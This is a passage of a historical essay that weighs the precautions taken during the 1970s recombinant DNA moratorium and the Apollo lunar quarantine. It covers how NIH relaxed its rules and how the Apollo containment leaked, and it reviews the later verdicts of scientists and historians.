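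This criticism is serious, but the experiment still had some value. NIH's 1976 rules required weakened hosts for work of this kind, so the test was a fair check on what those rules allowed. It gave weaker support for allowing the same work in ordinary *E. coli* K-12. Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The second claim is wrong, since *Science* published the group's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979.

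| Fear in 1974 | Main evidence by 1979 | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| K-12 would colonise people | Volunteers swallowed it and soon lost it | People taking antibiotics |
| Foreign DNA would make K-12 cause epidemics | Expert agreement at Falmouth | Other host bacteria, and illness in a single worker |
| Plasmids would spread to normal gut bacteria | Transfer was rare in volunteers | Conditions that favour bacteria with the plasmid |
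| Bacteria would transmit tumour viruses | Polyoma bacteria did not infect mice | Human viruses, and hardier hosts |
| New toxins or drug resistance would make germs worse | None that removed the concern | The hazard itself |

For the hazards in the last row, researchers already knew that botulinum toxin is deadly and that resistant infections are hard to treat, but not whether a spliced organism would reach anyone, which depended on the host. NIH's guidelines still require special review before researchers clone genes for very potent toxins or give a germ resistance to a drug that doctors use against it. The Type 1 experiments of 1974 were a broad class, and many were harmless, but the concern behind them was not simply a false alarm.

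### How NIH relaxed its rules

NIH's committee on recombinant DNA began drafting looser rules in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth workshop. NIH published a proposal that September and held a public meeting on it in December. After further scientific meetings on viruses and plant diseases, it published a second proposal, 136 pages long, in the Federal Register in July 1978. It mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held another hearing. The revised guidelines appeared on December 22, 1978, about eighteen months after Falmouth and more than two months before the polyoma papers came out in *Science*.

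The revision lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those that NIH thought least hazardous. It also changed who made the decisions. The committee, which had started in 1975 with 14 members, all scientists, now had 25. At least six of them had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution. Talbot thinks the most important change was a standing procedure that let anyone propose an amendment. NIH used it to revise the rules about every three months.

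In January 1980, NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, according to the magazine Distillations. NIH was by then funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Distillations also reports that the guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981, but Talbot wrote in 1983 that they still bound every institution that received NIH money. Nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments eventually became exempt, according to the National Academies.

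Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in 1981 that the office had found the early fears of escaped microbes largely "ill-founded". The office also warned that the techniques carried some risk and that work on disease organisms still needed strict controls.

### What the moratorium cost

The moratorium's direct effect was to delay the experiments it covered by about seven months. Baltimore, for example, put aside polio studies that would have used the new technique. Grace writes that the pause slowed promising research. It surely did, but the loss is hard to estimate because much of the work could continue in other forms, and an experiment planned for August could still be done in March.

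Some scientists also gave up the chance to be first. Berg did so before the moratorium began, when he postponed his own bacterial experiment in 1971. In 1973 his student John Morrow worked with Cohen and Boyer to put toad genes into *E. coli*, and Berg learned of it only after they had succeeded. Yi describes how upset Berg was that another group had cloned animal genes first.

### What the later rules cost

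The rules that followed were more burdensome. Scientists who lacked the special laboratories or weakened bacteria they now needed could wait, change their plans or move.

Thomas Maniatis, a molecular biologist at Harvard, left his laboratory there to work in the more secure facilities at Cold Spring Harbor. Biogen, a biotechnology company founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, Victor McElheny, who had covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, connects both decisions with the fear that a patchwork of regulations would cripple the industry in the United States. Maniatis's move is a clear case of displaced work. The Biogen example is weaker, because a company may have several reasons for choosing a city and McElheny does not show that Biogen would otherwise have built in the United States.

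Scientists also complied less fully than they had in 1974. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. The moratorium had been easier to observe because it was short and there was less money to be made at the time.

Research continued under the rules. By February 1978 scientists had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant molecules, and by 1983 they had made bacteria produce insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Berg and Singer acknowledge that useful products took longer to arrive than people at Asilomar had predicted. They attribute the delay to the difficulty of the experiments, so blaming all of it on regulation would overstate the effect of the rules.

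Sixteen bills on recombinant DNA came before Congress in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified at hearings. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Another proposal would have punished violations with imprisonment and fines of up to $50,000. No bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate, but Berg spent so much time at city councils, universities and hearings that he could do little research. He told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

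It is hard to say how much of this was due to the moratorium. Watson thought the scientists had brought it on themselves by raising the alarm. Berg and Singer argue instead that scientists avoided restrictive national laws because they had been open about the risks. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened if the public had first heard of gene splicing from somebody else.

### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

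The best-known local fight began when Harvard sought permission to build a containment laboratory for genetic research. The mayor of Cambridge, Al Vellucci, enjoyed quarrelling with the university. He suggested to reporters that its scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council called a hearing for June 23, 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Residents and reporters packed City Hall. NIH sent Singer to testify, and the meeting lasted until one in the morning.

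Two weeks later the council asked for a three-month halt, then extended it by another three, which is why Distillations gives its length as three months and Talbot as six. The halt covered only research at the P3 and P4 levels, the two strictest, at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Simpler gene splicing could continue.

The council also appointed a review board of local people, including a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. They visited laboratories, watched Baltimore debate the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed the research, and heard at least 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted their report in February.

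Scientists often remember Cambridge as the low point of the affair, and the halt there did delay Harvard researchers who needed a P3 laboratory. But after half a year of study, a board of amateurs reached conclusions close to those of NIH's experts. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns later made the NIH guidelines mandatory too. The Cambridge city council imposed its halt separately, more than a year after the national moratorium had ended, so critics should not add its six months to the moratorium's seven.

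### Watson's case against the moratorium

Watson was the harshest of those who thought the moratorium overcautious. He called it "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", and himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. In 1977 he wrote that the affair was "hopelessly overblown" and a "tactical mistake", and he blamed scientists who were frightened of their own bad dreams. Distillations, which collects these remarks, adds that the episode reminded him of the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

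Watson had once been more worried about laboratory hazards. At the first Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, a Yale virologist suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. Watson objected that the victims could easily be people who had nothing to do with the research.

Watson was already calling for an end to the moratorium in February 1975, before Falmouth, the polyoma tests or years of uneventful research, so hindsight bias cannot explain why he first changed his mind. At Asilomar he complained that the scientists could not even measure the risks. He and Lederberg also feared that rules against unmeasured dangers would bring the police into the laboratory.

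This is a reasonable argument against permanent regulation, because a rule based on a guess has no obvious end point, but it is a poor argument against a short pause, since people usually respond to an unmeasured danger by trying to measure it. The fallout shelters are also a poor comparison. Many were probably useless, but nuclear war was a real possibility in the early 1960s, and the fact that it didn't happen does not prove that people were silly to fear it.

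### Berg's changing answers

In March 1977 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg on television whether he regretted speaking out. Berg replied that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

Less than a year later he was more critical. In February 1978 he drafted a sequel to the 1974 letter, pointing out that the 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He also cited the experts' agreement about K-12 and signs that similar recombinations happen in nature, and called the earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted".

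Berg never published it. He meant it to persuade Congress that a special law was unnecessary, so he had a reason to put the point strongly. The word "unwarranted" goes further than his evidence did. The 250 studies helped show that the hazards were smaller than he had feared, but not that he had been wrong to worry before the studies were done. Many of them also took place under containment, so they did not fully test the hazards.

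In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists overwhelmingly believed those who had seen no risk were right. They still considered the caution prudent, because nobody had the data at the time. They particularly valued guidelines that began strict and could be relaxed as knowledge accumulated, and complained that other regulators often leave strict rules in place after a risk turns out to be minimal. Berg became proud of Asilomar as he grew older. "We bungled things," he admitted, "but we built some sort of edifice."

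Neither of them was neutral, but both conceded that their opponents had been right about the hazard.

### Other scientists' verdicts

Baltimore, another organiser, continued to defend the moratorium. For the fiftieth anniversary he told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did." He may have meant the politics, since he is very unlikely to have meant an epidemic. Nobody can test his claim or Watson's claim that silence would have been wiser.

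Stanley Falkow, a plasmid specialist who served on one of the Asilomar working groups, had complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms, who had the most experience of handling them safely. But he did not conclude that pauses were a mistake. In 2012 influenza researchers halted experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily, and the journal *mBio* asked him to comment in light of the 1970s. According to Infection Control Today, he answered that the work should go forward once scientists had agreed on standard guidelines with the public, using common sense and scientific creativity. The organisers of the 1974 moratorium had tried to do something similar, but they mostly left out the public.

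Grace, who had no part in the events, gives the most careful verdict. She finds that the dangers were "close to non-existent", so the precautions prevented little or no harm. But she points out that people can urge caution without thinking disaster is likely. A scientist who put the chance of serious harm at 2% and asked for a short pause was not proved wrong when no harm came, although a colleague who put it at one in a million made the better forecast.

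Grace reports that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. She found no strong evidence that the world had come close to danger, and no strong argument for safety that people plainly should have seen in advance. She tentatively sides with the scientists because most of the relevant ones at the time thought the concern worth acting on. Their agreement is not very strong evidence, though, because many of them worked in the same few fields and lacked the same expertise.

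She also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escaped from laboratories once a month and better containment halved the rate. This would halve the harm from a germ that caused brief stomach aches, but it would delay disaster by only about a month if the germ could destroy civilisation. The rules of the 1970s would probably have reduced moderate hazards, but they offered much less protection against the worst ones people imagined.

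Biochemists were moving into microbiology without learning how to handle microbes, and the controversy forced them to handle them more safely, a benefit that did not depend on recombinant DNA being hazardous. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both told Grace that safer laboratory practice was among Asilomar's most important results.

### The historians' complaint

Historians have mostly asked a different question from Watson's, and many think the scientists worried about too few things and kept the decisions for themselves.

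When Baltimore opened the 1975 conference, he ruled out discussion of genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of gene splicing. The organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but they did not. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, objected that the participants looked only at experiments they were interested in doing, and so overlooked commercial and other non-academic uses. The lawyer Alexander Capron had made a related point at the conference, telling the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision.

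Berg and Singer reply that the organisers narrowed the agenda on purpose, because they had little time, the danger to public health was the urgent question, and human genetic engineering was still remote. This is a good defence of the agenda for a four-day meeting, but it is less convincing as a reason for leaving out commerce, which was not remote.

Yi recounts that in the spring of 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read McElheny's *New York Times* report on the cloning of toad genes. Reimers persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should patent the technique. Cohen filed the internal disclosure on June 24, about a month before *Science* printed the letter in which he and Boyer asked colleagues to defer certain experiments. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the moratorium.

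Stanford told NIH that it would use the patent to help prevent misuse, but Reimers conceded that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to the invention. On February 10, 1975, two weeks before the conference, Reimers reported on a discussion with Stanford biochemists who had helped lead the moratorium. They were concerned about how it would look for the university to seek a patent while telling everyone else to "go slow". They discussed giving the patent to an outside body or dropping it. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would distract from the talks on safety.

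None of this shows that the moratorium was a cover for business. Stanford had a legal deadline because the first results had been published in November 1973, and filing papers did not require anyone to perform a deferred experiment. Cohen also said he would take no personal profit. But people setting the technique's safety rules had acquired a financial interest in it, and the public had no say in what to do about that.

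The fiftieth anniversary brought out the same division. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy was a model of scientific self-regulation that protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. Berg, by contrast, had told Grace that scientists won a great deal of public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work. Both may be right about different periods. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who organised an anniversary meeting, was more sympathetic than Hurlbut and asked people to recover what it felt like when the science was unsettled and experts were still changing their minds.

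The historians' criticism is compatible with Watson's, because a group can overestimate the danger of K-12 and also pay too little attention to patents, weapons or eugenics. But a critic who cites the historians as evidence that the moratorium was too cautious has misread them.

### What biologists could have known in 1974

Some of the reassuring arguments were already available in 1974, since they did not depend on later experiments. Microbiologists knew that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species cause disease and that it is hard to make new bacteria settle in the gut. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* (1977) recalls that early in the twentieth century Mechnikov tried and failed to replace harmful gut bacteria with those in yogurt. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, used an evolutionary argument much like NIH's in 1976 to argue that foreign genes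 would handicap the bacteria carrying them.

The signatories could also have obtained evidence on K-12 itself. Smith had published feeding experiments with other strains of *E. coli* in 1969, and testing K-12 by the same method would have taken weeks. The strongest point against the signatories is that they worried about *E. coli* in the human gut but did not find out how well their own laboratory strain survived there.

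The evidence on tumour viruses was harder to get. To test whether bacteria carrying viral DNA could infect an animal, researchers had to make such bacteria, which was one of the experiments the letter had asked them to defer. NIH could have arranged the test in a high-containment laboratory in 1975, but virologists did not meet to plan it until 1976 and published the results in 1979.

Other evidence did not exist until 1977, when biologists discovered that animal genes are full of interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can make a working protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so an animal gene copied straight into *E. coli* will usually produce nothing useful or harmful. This removes much of the worry about random pieces of animal DNA. Researchers used recombinant DNA to establish how common the interruptions are, so a longer or wider moratorium would have delayed this evidence,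 which was one of the best reasons for ending the moratorium.

The moratorium helped bring some evidence forward, as its proposers had intended. It gave Anderson and Smith an international audience within seven months and led to the committee that later reviewed the Falmouth findings.

The restrictions that followed are harder to defend. The main feeding results were in print by the summer of 1975, yet in 1976 NIH made the rules stricter than those of Asilomar. NIH then took eighteen months after Falmouth to loosen them. It did not issue a final plan for research on the risks of recombinant DNA until September 1979, nine months after it had begun to relax the rules.

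## The Apollo quarantine against lunar microbes

NASA had to prepare a quarantine before it had any Moon rocks to examine. Once astronauts brought rocks home, scientists could examine them to find out whether the Moon had germs, whereas the biologists of 1974 needed years of experiments to learn how dangerous their bacteria were. Apollo 11, the first mission to land people on the Moon, returned on July 24, 1969. Its three astronauts went into isolation while scientists fed lunar dust to cockroaches and injected it into mice. Nobody found a lunar microbe on Apollo 11 or any later mission.

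### Why a few scientists thought there might be life on the Moon

Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless. Its surface has no liquid water and almost no air, and its temperature swings violently. It is exposed to ultraviolet light and particles from the Sun, and to tiny meteoroids that hit it at enormous speed. "If you really wanted to try to design a sterile surface," the NASA geologist Elbert King said later, "this was it" (quoted in William Compton's NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, now online at Apollo Explorer).

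Scientists who worried about lunar microbes were mostly concerned with those below the surface. The Space Science Board, a National Academy of Sciences panel that advised NASA, suggested that microbes might be very well preserved not far down, where it was cold, airless and sheltered from radiation. Laboratories preserve bacteria in a similar way, by freezing and drying them in a vacuum.

One idea was that life had begun on the Moon at about the time it began on Earth, and another was that it had arrived later. Lockheed's director of spacecraft sterilisation pointed out that debris from space had been hitting the Moon for many millions of years, and that some of it could have carried living things.

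The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1962 that astronauts might bring home organisms that could destroy life on Earth. He admitted that the chance was extremely small, but thought the organisms might "multiply explosively" once they arrived. Others feared an epidemic like those that followed when Europeans carried smallpox and measles to peoples without immunity. That comparison is weak, because those germs had already adapted to humans and a microbe from the Moon would not have. The danger of a microbe that outgrew its rivals in the soil or the sea is harder to dismiss, since it would not need a host.

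NASA had one more reason for calm. Even if something lived deep underground, the first crews would dig only four to six inches.

In March 1966 George Mueller, who ran NASA's manned space flight office, told Congress that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was one in a hundred million. Later that year he said it was one in a billion, which he called the biologists' best estimate. Carter (2001) points out in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* that the estimated risk had fallen tenfold between hearings. Neither number deserves much trust, because nobody had learned anything new about the Moon's biology in that time.

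### The warnings of 1960 to 1964

The Space Science Board first raised the matter in February 1960, when it advised NASA and other agencies to set up a committee on interplanetary quarantine. In June 1962 it warned that alien organisms could cause "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind" and recommended quarantine for returning astronauts, spacecraft and samples. NASA did very little in response to either. The historian Michael Meltzer explains in NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) that the young agency had more urgent problems, that biologists had little influence there, and that most space scientists thought the risk extremely small.

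At a budget hearing in April 1963, Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about germs from the Moon. NASA promised to study the question but did not.

Engineers at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston were more concerned about protecting the Moon rocks, which ordinary air and bacteria could spoil for research. In February 1964 they proposed a single vacuum chamber, about ten feet square and seven feet high, for opening the boxes of rocks. By July they wanted an 8,000-square-foot laboratory, but they still had no plans for a quarantine.

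On July 29 and 30, 1964, the Space Science Board brought together NASA, the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture, the Army's biological laboratories and several universities to discuss back contamination. The participants thought life on the Moon very unlikely, but concluded that nobody could rationally rule it out and that failing to find life would not prove there was none. Someone in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside the latter statement in a copy of the report.

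The joke has some force. Nobody can prove that witches do not exist either, and a rule that demands precautions against everything not yet disproved would never let anyone stop. But the participants had a better argument as well, which was that the harm might be enormous and irreversible. They recommended that NASA:

- isolate astronauts, spacecraft and samples as soon as they returned;
- keep the astronauts in quarantine for at least three weeks, though some participants preferred four or five;
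- examine the samples behind "absolute biological barriers";
- rehearse the whole procedure with harmless microbes;
- test lunar material on plants and animals.

### How the Public Health Service forced NASA to act

In February 1965 a committee under Harry Hess, the chairman of the Space Science Board, told NASA to quarantine all lunar material until biologists had cleared it. This surprised officials at headquarters and in Houston. The Public Health Service, which had legal power to keep infectious disease out of the United States, wanted stricter precautions. In July its representatives asked NASA to clear the samples at an isolated station before bringing them into the country, though they eventually accepted a laboratory on the mainland.

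NASA and the health officials met again in Houston on September 27. King argued that sunlight and vacuum had sterilised the surface, so only samples from deeper down needed strict isolation. James Goddard, the head of the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anybody could be certain that no microbe survived anywhere on the Moon, even in a sheltered spot. When nobody could, Goddard insisted on strict quarantine for everything, even if it cost $50 million. NASA's staff asked whether the astronauts could enter the country if the recovery crew handled them like astronauts from earlier flights, and the health officials emphatically refused.

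Goddard won the argument by asking for certainty, which no scientist could give him. He did not have to say how unlikely a danger must be for him to ignore it.

A month later Owen Maynard, an engineering chief in Houston, told his staff to assume that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth." He meant this as the starting point for a first study, and he accepted that the study might show the problems to be insurmountable. NASA was also worried about its reputation, because the whole Apollo programme could suffer if newspapers reported that it had ignored the Academy's warnings.

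In early 1966 NASA and the regulatory agencies formed the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, chaired by David Sencer, Goddard's successor in Atlanta. The regulators refused to let NASA call the committee "advisory", but they gave up most of their power in an agreement of August 1967. From then on they could take no action that affected the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee, including NASA, recommended it. NASA could also override containment without consulting the committee if it considered this necessary for the safety of the mission. The health officials who had made NASA build a quarantine therefore could not make NASA enforce it strictly.

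### What the Lunar Receiving Laboratory cost

Staff at the new laboratory in Houston had to keep Earth's air and germs away from the lunar rocks, and contain anything alive in them. Before asking for money, NASA checked whether an existing building would do. Of the twelve sites it examined closely, only the Army's hospital at Fort Detrick in Maryland came near the required standard, but converting it would have been expensive and disrupted the Army's work.

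Historians quote several prices for the laboratory, which cover different things.

| Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | February 1965 | The Hess committee's estimate for a minimal laboratory for quarantine, biological tests and radiation measurements |
| $6.5 million | Before October 1965 | An earlier estimate, before the full cost of quarantine |
| $9.1 million | October 1965 | Estimated construction of the 86,000-square-foot laboratory, with quarantine |
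| About $7 million | October 1965 | Estimated special equipment, on top of construction |
| $1.6 million a year | October 1965 | Estimated running costs, with a staff of about 80 |
| $8.1 million | August 1966 | Money that Congress actually approved for construction |

Goddard's $50 million does not belong in the table. In Compton's account, Goddard meant only that quarantine would be worthwhile even if it cost that much, whereas Carter treats the figure as an estimate of the programme's possible cost over four years.

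The National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* attributes the rise in the building's cost from $6.5 million to $9.1 million to quarantine. This $2.6 million increase is a better measure of what the fear of germs added to the building than the full price, because NASA would have wanted a clean laboratory for the rocks anyway. It excludes the extra equipment, staff and recovery work. A 2023 New York Times article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Cosmic Luck*, puts spending on the laboratory at tens of millions of dollars. That is more than the original estimates for construction and equipment combined, so it may include running costs or allow for inflation.

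No member of Congress wanted to oppose protection against deadly germs. James Fulton, a Republican from Pennsylvania, objected that NASA was duplicating buildings it already had, but the House approved the full $9.1 million in a bill that passed 349 to 10. The Senate then cut the sum by $1 million. Even the full amount was less than 0.2% of the roughly $5 billion NASA requested for the year.

### From the Moon to release

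NASA isolated the crew before the flight as well, partly so that nobody would mistake an ordinary illness for a lunar one. The quarantine after the landing went as follows:

1. Before leaving the Moon, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were to brush the dust off their spacesuits and leave behind equipment they no longer needed. They also had to vacuum the lunar module, the small craft in which they had landed.
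2. They rejoined Michael Collins in the command module, the capsule that would take all three home. Higher air pressure in the capsule was supposed to stop dust drifting in from the lunar module. During the three-day journey the crew had to vacuum again, while the capsule's air passed repeatedly through filters.
3. After the capsule came down in the Pacific, swimmers passed in biological isolation garments, overalls with masks that filtered the astronauts' breath. The swimmers disinfected the area around the hatch and vents, and sprayed the astronauts with bleach when they climbed into a raft.
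4. A helicopter took the astronauts to the aircraft carrier *Hornet*. They walked across the hangar deck into a sealed trailer, which NASA had converted from an Airstream caravan to hold six people for ten days. President Nixon congratulated them through its window.
5. The ship carried the trailer to Hawaii, and an aircraft took it on to Houston. The astronauts reached the laboratory early on July 27, together with a doctor and a technician who had shared the trailer. The rocks had arrived two days earlier.
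6. The astronauts lived behind the laboratory's biological barrier until the committee agreed to release them on August 11. NASA counted the 21 days from their first contact with lunar dust, so they spent only about 18 of them on Earth.

Laboratory technicians had to sign an agreement that they would not break out if ordered into quarantine, and that their families would not claim their bodies. In a catastrophe, armed guards would have sealed the building, and NASA might have buried it under earth and concrete.

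### Testing the lunar dust

The biologists wanted to know whether anything in the samples would grow, and whether the samples would harm living things. *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, describes how they looked for bacteria and fungi. They put lunar material into many culture media, at temperatures from 4°C to 55°C, in air, in air with added carbon dioxide, and in nitrogen. To look for viruses, they injected extracts of the material into eggs and baby mice, and added the extracts to cells from humans, monkeys, cattle, pigs, ducks and fish.

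Biologists exposed 35 plant species to lunar material from the first two landings and 15 animal species to material from the first four. They mixed the dust into insects' food, kept fish and shrimp in water containing it, and injected it into quail and mice. For Apollo 14, they drilled small holes in oyster shells and put the dust in directly.

None of these tests revealed a lunar organism. Many oysters died during the Apollo 11 and 14 tests, but so did oysters that had received no lunar material. Some minnows died because someone had spilled bleach. Ferns, lettuce and tobacco cells often did better with lunar material, apparently because it supplied minerals.

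One result remained unexplained. Extracts from a mixture of two Apollo 11 core samples killed every species of microbe tested on them, but the scientists could not reproduce the effect with other samples from the same cores. Even if the effect was real, it suggested a poison, since nothing was growing in the mixture.

### Where each barrier leaked

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, used NASA's archives to reconstruct the quarantine for a 2023 paper in the journal *Isis*. He thinks any lunar microbes would probably have infected the astronauts, reached the Pacific and escaped from the laboratory. "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed," he wrote, as quoted in IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*.

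The first weakness was the dust, which Armstrong and Aldrin were exposed to as soon as they took off their helmets in the lunar module. Armstrong noticed that it smelled like wet gunpowder. Carter writes that they saw very little loose material in the cabin, but a vacuum cleaner could not have removed all of the finest dust, and a few grains would have been enough to carry microbes.

At 10,000 feet the capsule opened vents to let in fresh air, which also let cabin air out into the atmosphere. NASA considered a filter but rejected it because it would have weighed 30 pounds.

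NASA originally planned to lift the closed capsule onto the ship and open it there. In October 1966 it found that no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to do this in rough seas with the astronauts inside. Engineers later studied reinforcing the capsule's lifting ring, according to Apollo Explorer, but time was running out. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the crews, refused to let them take the risk. He also said that filtering the floating capsule's air would make the capsule dangerously hot and stuffy within about ten minutes. His caution was understandable, since Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank.

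The astronauts therefore left through an open hatch at sea. They wore the isolation garments, but the swimmers had to open the hatch to pass them in. The garments later turned out to contain seawater, which suggests that they leaked.

The interagency committee had at first accepted an ocean recovery because it believed the capsule's filters would clean the air on the way home. It had largely ignored dust on surfaces, and it raised the issue again in 1968. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, said that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless.

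Inspectors found 140 deficiencies in the laboratory in late 1968. In a month-long rehearsal the following March, none of the building's laboratories completed the work without a break in containment. John Hodge, who had led the inspection, proposed testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, which is rarely fatal but can make people ill for days. NASA and the committee refused because a leak might have incapacitated much of Houston. This was sensible, but it meant nobody ever tested the building with a live germ of that kind. Staff signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

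The scientists handled rocks through rubber gloves built into the walls of sealed cabinets, and the gloves sometimes tore. On August 1 a glove ruptured, and two technicians had to join the astronauts in quarantine. Four days later a leak in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, exposed four more people. A photographic technician also found his hand covered in black dust after he picked up a film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the Moon.

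Carter counts only two breaks in containment during Apollo 11 and six people sent into quarantine, but Degroot found that 24 workers were exposed. Carter's judgment that the laboratory "functioned well" is therefore too generous, though not every exposure let something out of the building. When a worker touched lunar dust and then went into quarantine, the inner barrier had failed but the outer one had held. Unreported leaks were more serious, as was an accident during the Apollo 12 quarantine, when a cut glove exposed a group of people to lunar material. Eleven went into isolation, but others ran away before the guards arrived.

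The rules also had a flaw. If an astronaut had a medical emergency that the laboratory could not handle, the staff were to break quarantine to save his life, so the sicker a lunar germ made him, the more likely they were to take him out of quarantine.

### What officials knew and what they told the public

NASA's leaders knew about most of these weaknesses before the launch. On April 7, 1969, Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that the plan for leaving the capsule violated the principle of containment. In a second letter the same day, he said regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes, and listed 22. Vishniac complained that NASA was using the pace of the programme to "brush aside the inconvenient restraints" of quarantine.

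Sencer nevertheless accepted the recovery plan for the first mission. He called the risk of contamination theoretical and acceptable, provided the astronauts cleaned the capsule carefully. Carter suspects that Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who kept America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. Under the 1967 agreement, he could not have stopped the mission anyway.

In late 1968 two senior officials in Houston gave the public a more comforting account, telling reporters that NASA was taking every precaution and that the odds against contamination were tremendous. Asked what they would do if they found an organism, one of them joked, "panic." NASA received thousands of letters from worried people, many of whom had probably heard of Michael Crichton's new bestseller *The Andromeda Strain*, in which a germ from space nearly wipes out life on Earth.

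The officials were right about the odds, but NASA was not taking every precaution. It had already decided not to filter the capsule's air or keep the hatch shut until the capsule was on the ship. Degroot also argues that officials knew the quarantine probably would not protect the Earth from a real lunar organism, and that they kept most of the laboratory's failures from the public. Members of the committee did take their complaints to journalists before the launch, but readers of a few critical articles still could not have known how badly the rehearsals had gone.

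### How the quarantine ended

NASA relaxed its precautions almost immediately. The Apollo 12 astronauts, who returned in November 1969, wore ordinary flight suits and masks instead of the isolation garments. Early in 1970 the interagency committee reviewed the results from the first two landings and found that quarantine now looked unnecessary, according to Apollo Explorer. NASA kept it for Apollo 14, the next mission to reach the surface, but ended it in 1971, so the crews of the last three landings were not quarantined.

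By the end of the programme, scientists had tested 48 samples from six landing sites for life, some from nearly three metres down. The deepest samples were drilled on the last three missions, after NASA had dropped quarantine, even though the Space Science Board had thought microbes most likely to survive below the surface. By the time quarantine ended, however, scientists had found no life in samples from three sites, and there was little reason to expect a different result from the others.

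The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) now classes missions that bring material back from the Moon as "unrestricted Earth return", so they need no biological quarantine. Missions that return material from Mars are "restricted", and their samples must stay sealed until scientists have sterilised them or shown that they are safe.

### Was the quarantine needless?

Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's early manned flights, called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory." He blamed "a few scientists crying wolf."

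Kraft was right about the hazard. Scientists examined the Moon directly and found it lifeless, so the warning was a false alarm. A reader commenting on the blog post *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* wonders whether the tests could have detected a harmful organism from such a different environment. This is a fair doubt about the search for lunar life in general, but an organism that could not grow in any of these cultures, plants or animals would have been unlikely to overrun the Earth.

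King had made the scientific case for a sterile surface four years before the landing, so Kraft's view should not be put down to hindsight bias either. King's case was weakest on Goddard's sheltered spots, and one discovery seemed to support Goddard. The Apollo 12 crew brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, an unmanned probe that had been on the Moon for more than two years, and scientists found living bacteria inside it, of a kind common in humans. Carter says the bacteria had survived since a technician breathed on the camera before launch. But they may equally have come from someone in the Houston laboratory, so the discovery proves little either way.

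The samples cannot show that precautions were foolish in 1969, before anyone had seen them. Kraft needed to show that the danger was too unlikely to justify the cost. On the evidence of the time, his argument was respectable but not overwhelming, because although harm was very unlikely, it could have been vast, and the laboratory took a tiny part of NASA's budget.

### Would it have contained anything?

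The most damaging official verdict came from the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002). It praised the way NASA had prepared and distributed the rocks, but concluded that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure" because lethal microbes, had the Moon harbored any, would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. John Rummel, who twice served as NASA's planetary protection officer, told the New York Times that "we would have been toast" if lunar organisms could have reproduced in the sea.

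The evidence that containment failed in the Pacific is very strong, because the capsule's vents and hatch were routinely opened there on every landing mission. The case that it failed in Houston depends more on how many leaks went unrecorded. The council found many, and found that staff had little motivation to report them. Most physical scientists were sure the Moon was sterile, and they could see that NASA had already opened the capsule at sea.

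The quarantine offered almost no protection against a microbe that could multiply in seawater, but it might have delayed a disease that spread only between people, since the astronauts spent about 18 days on Earth away from almost everyone else. According to Degroot, the scientists of 1964 already expected microbes to escape eventually, and hoped in large part to slow them down until somebody could develop a defence.

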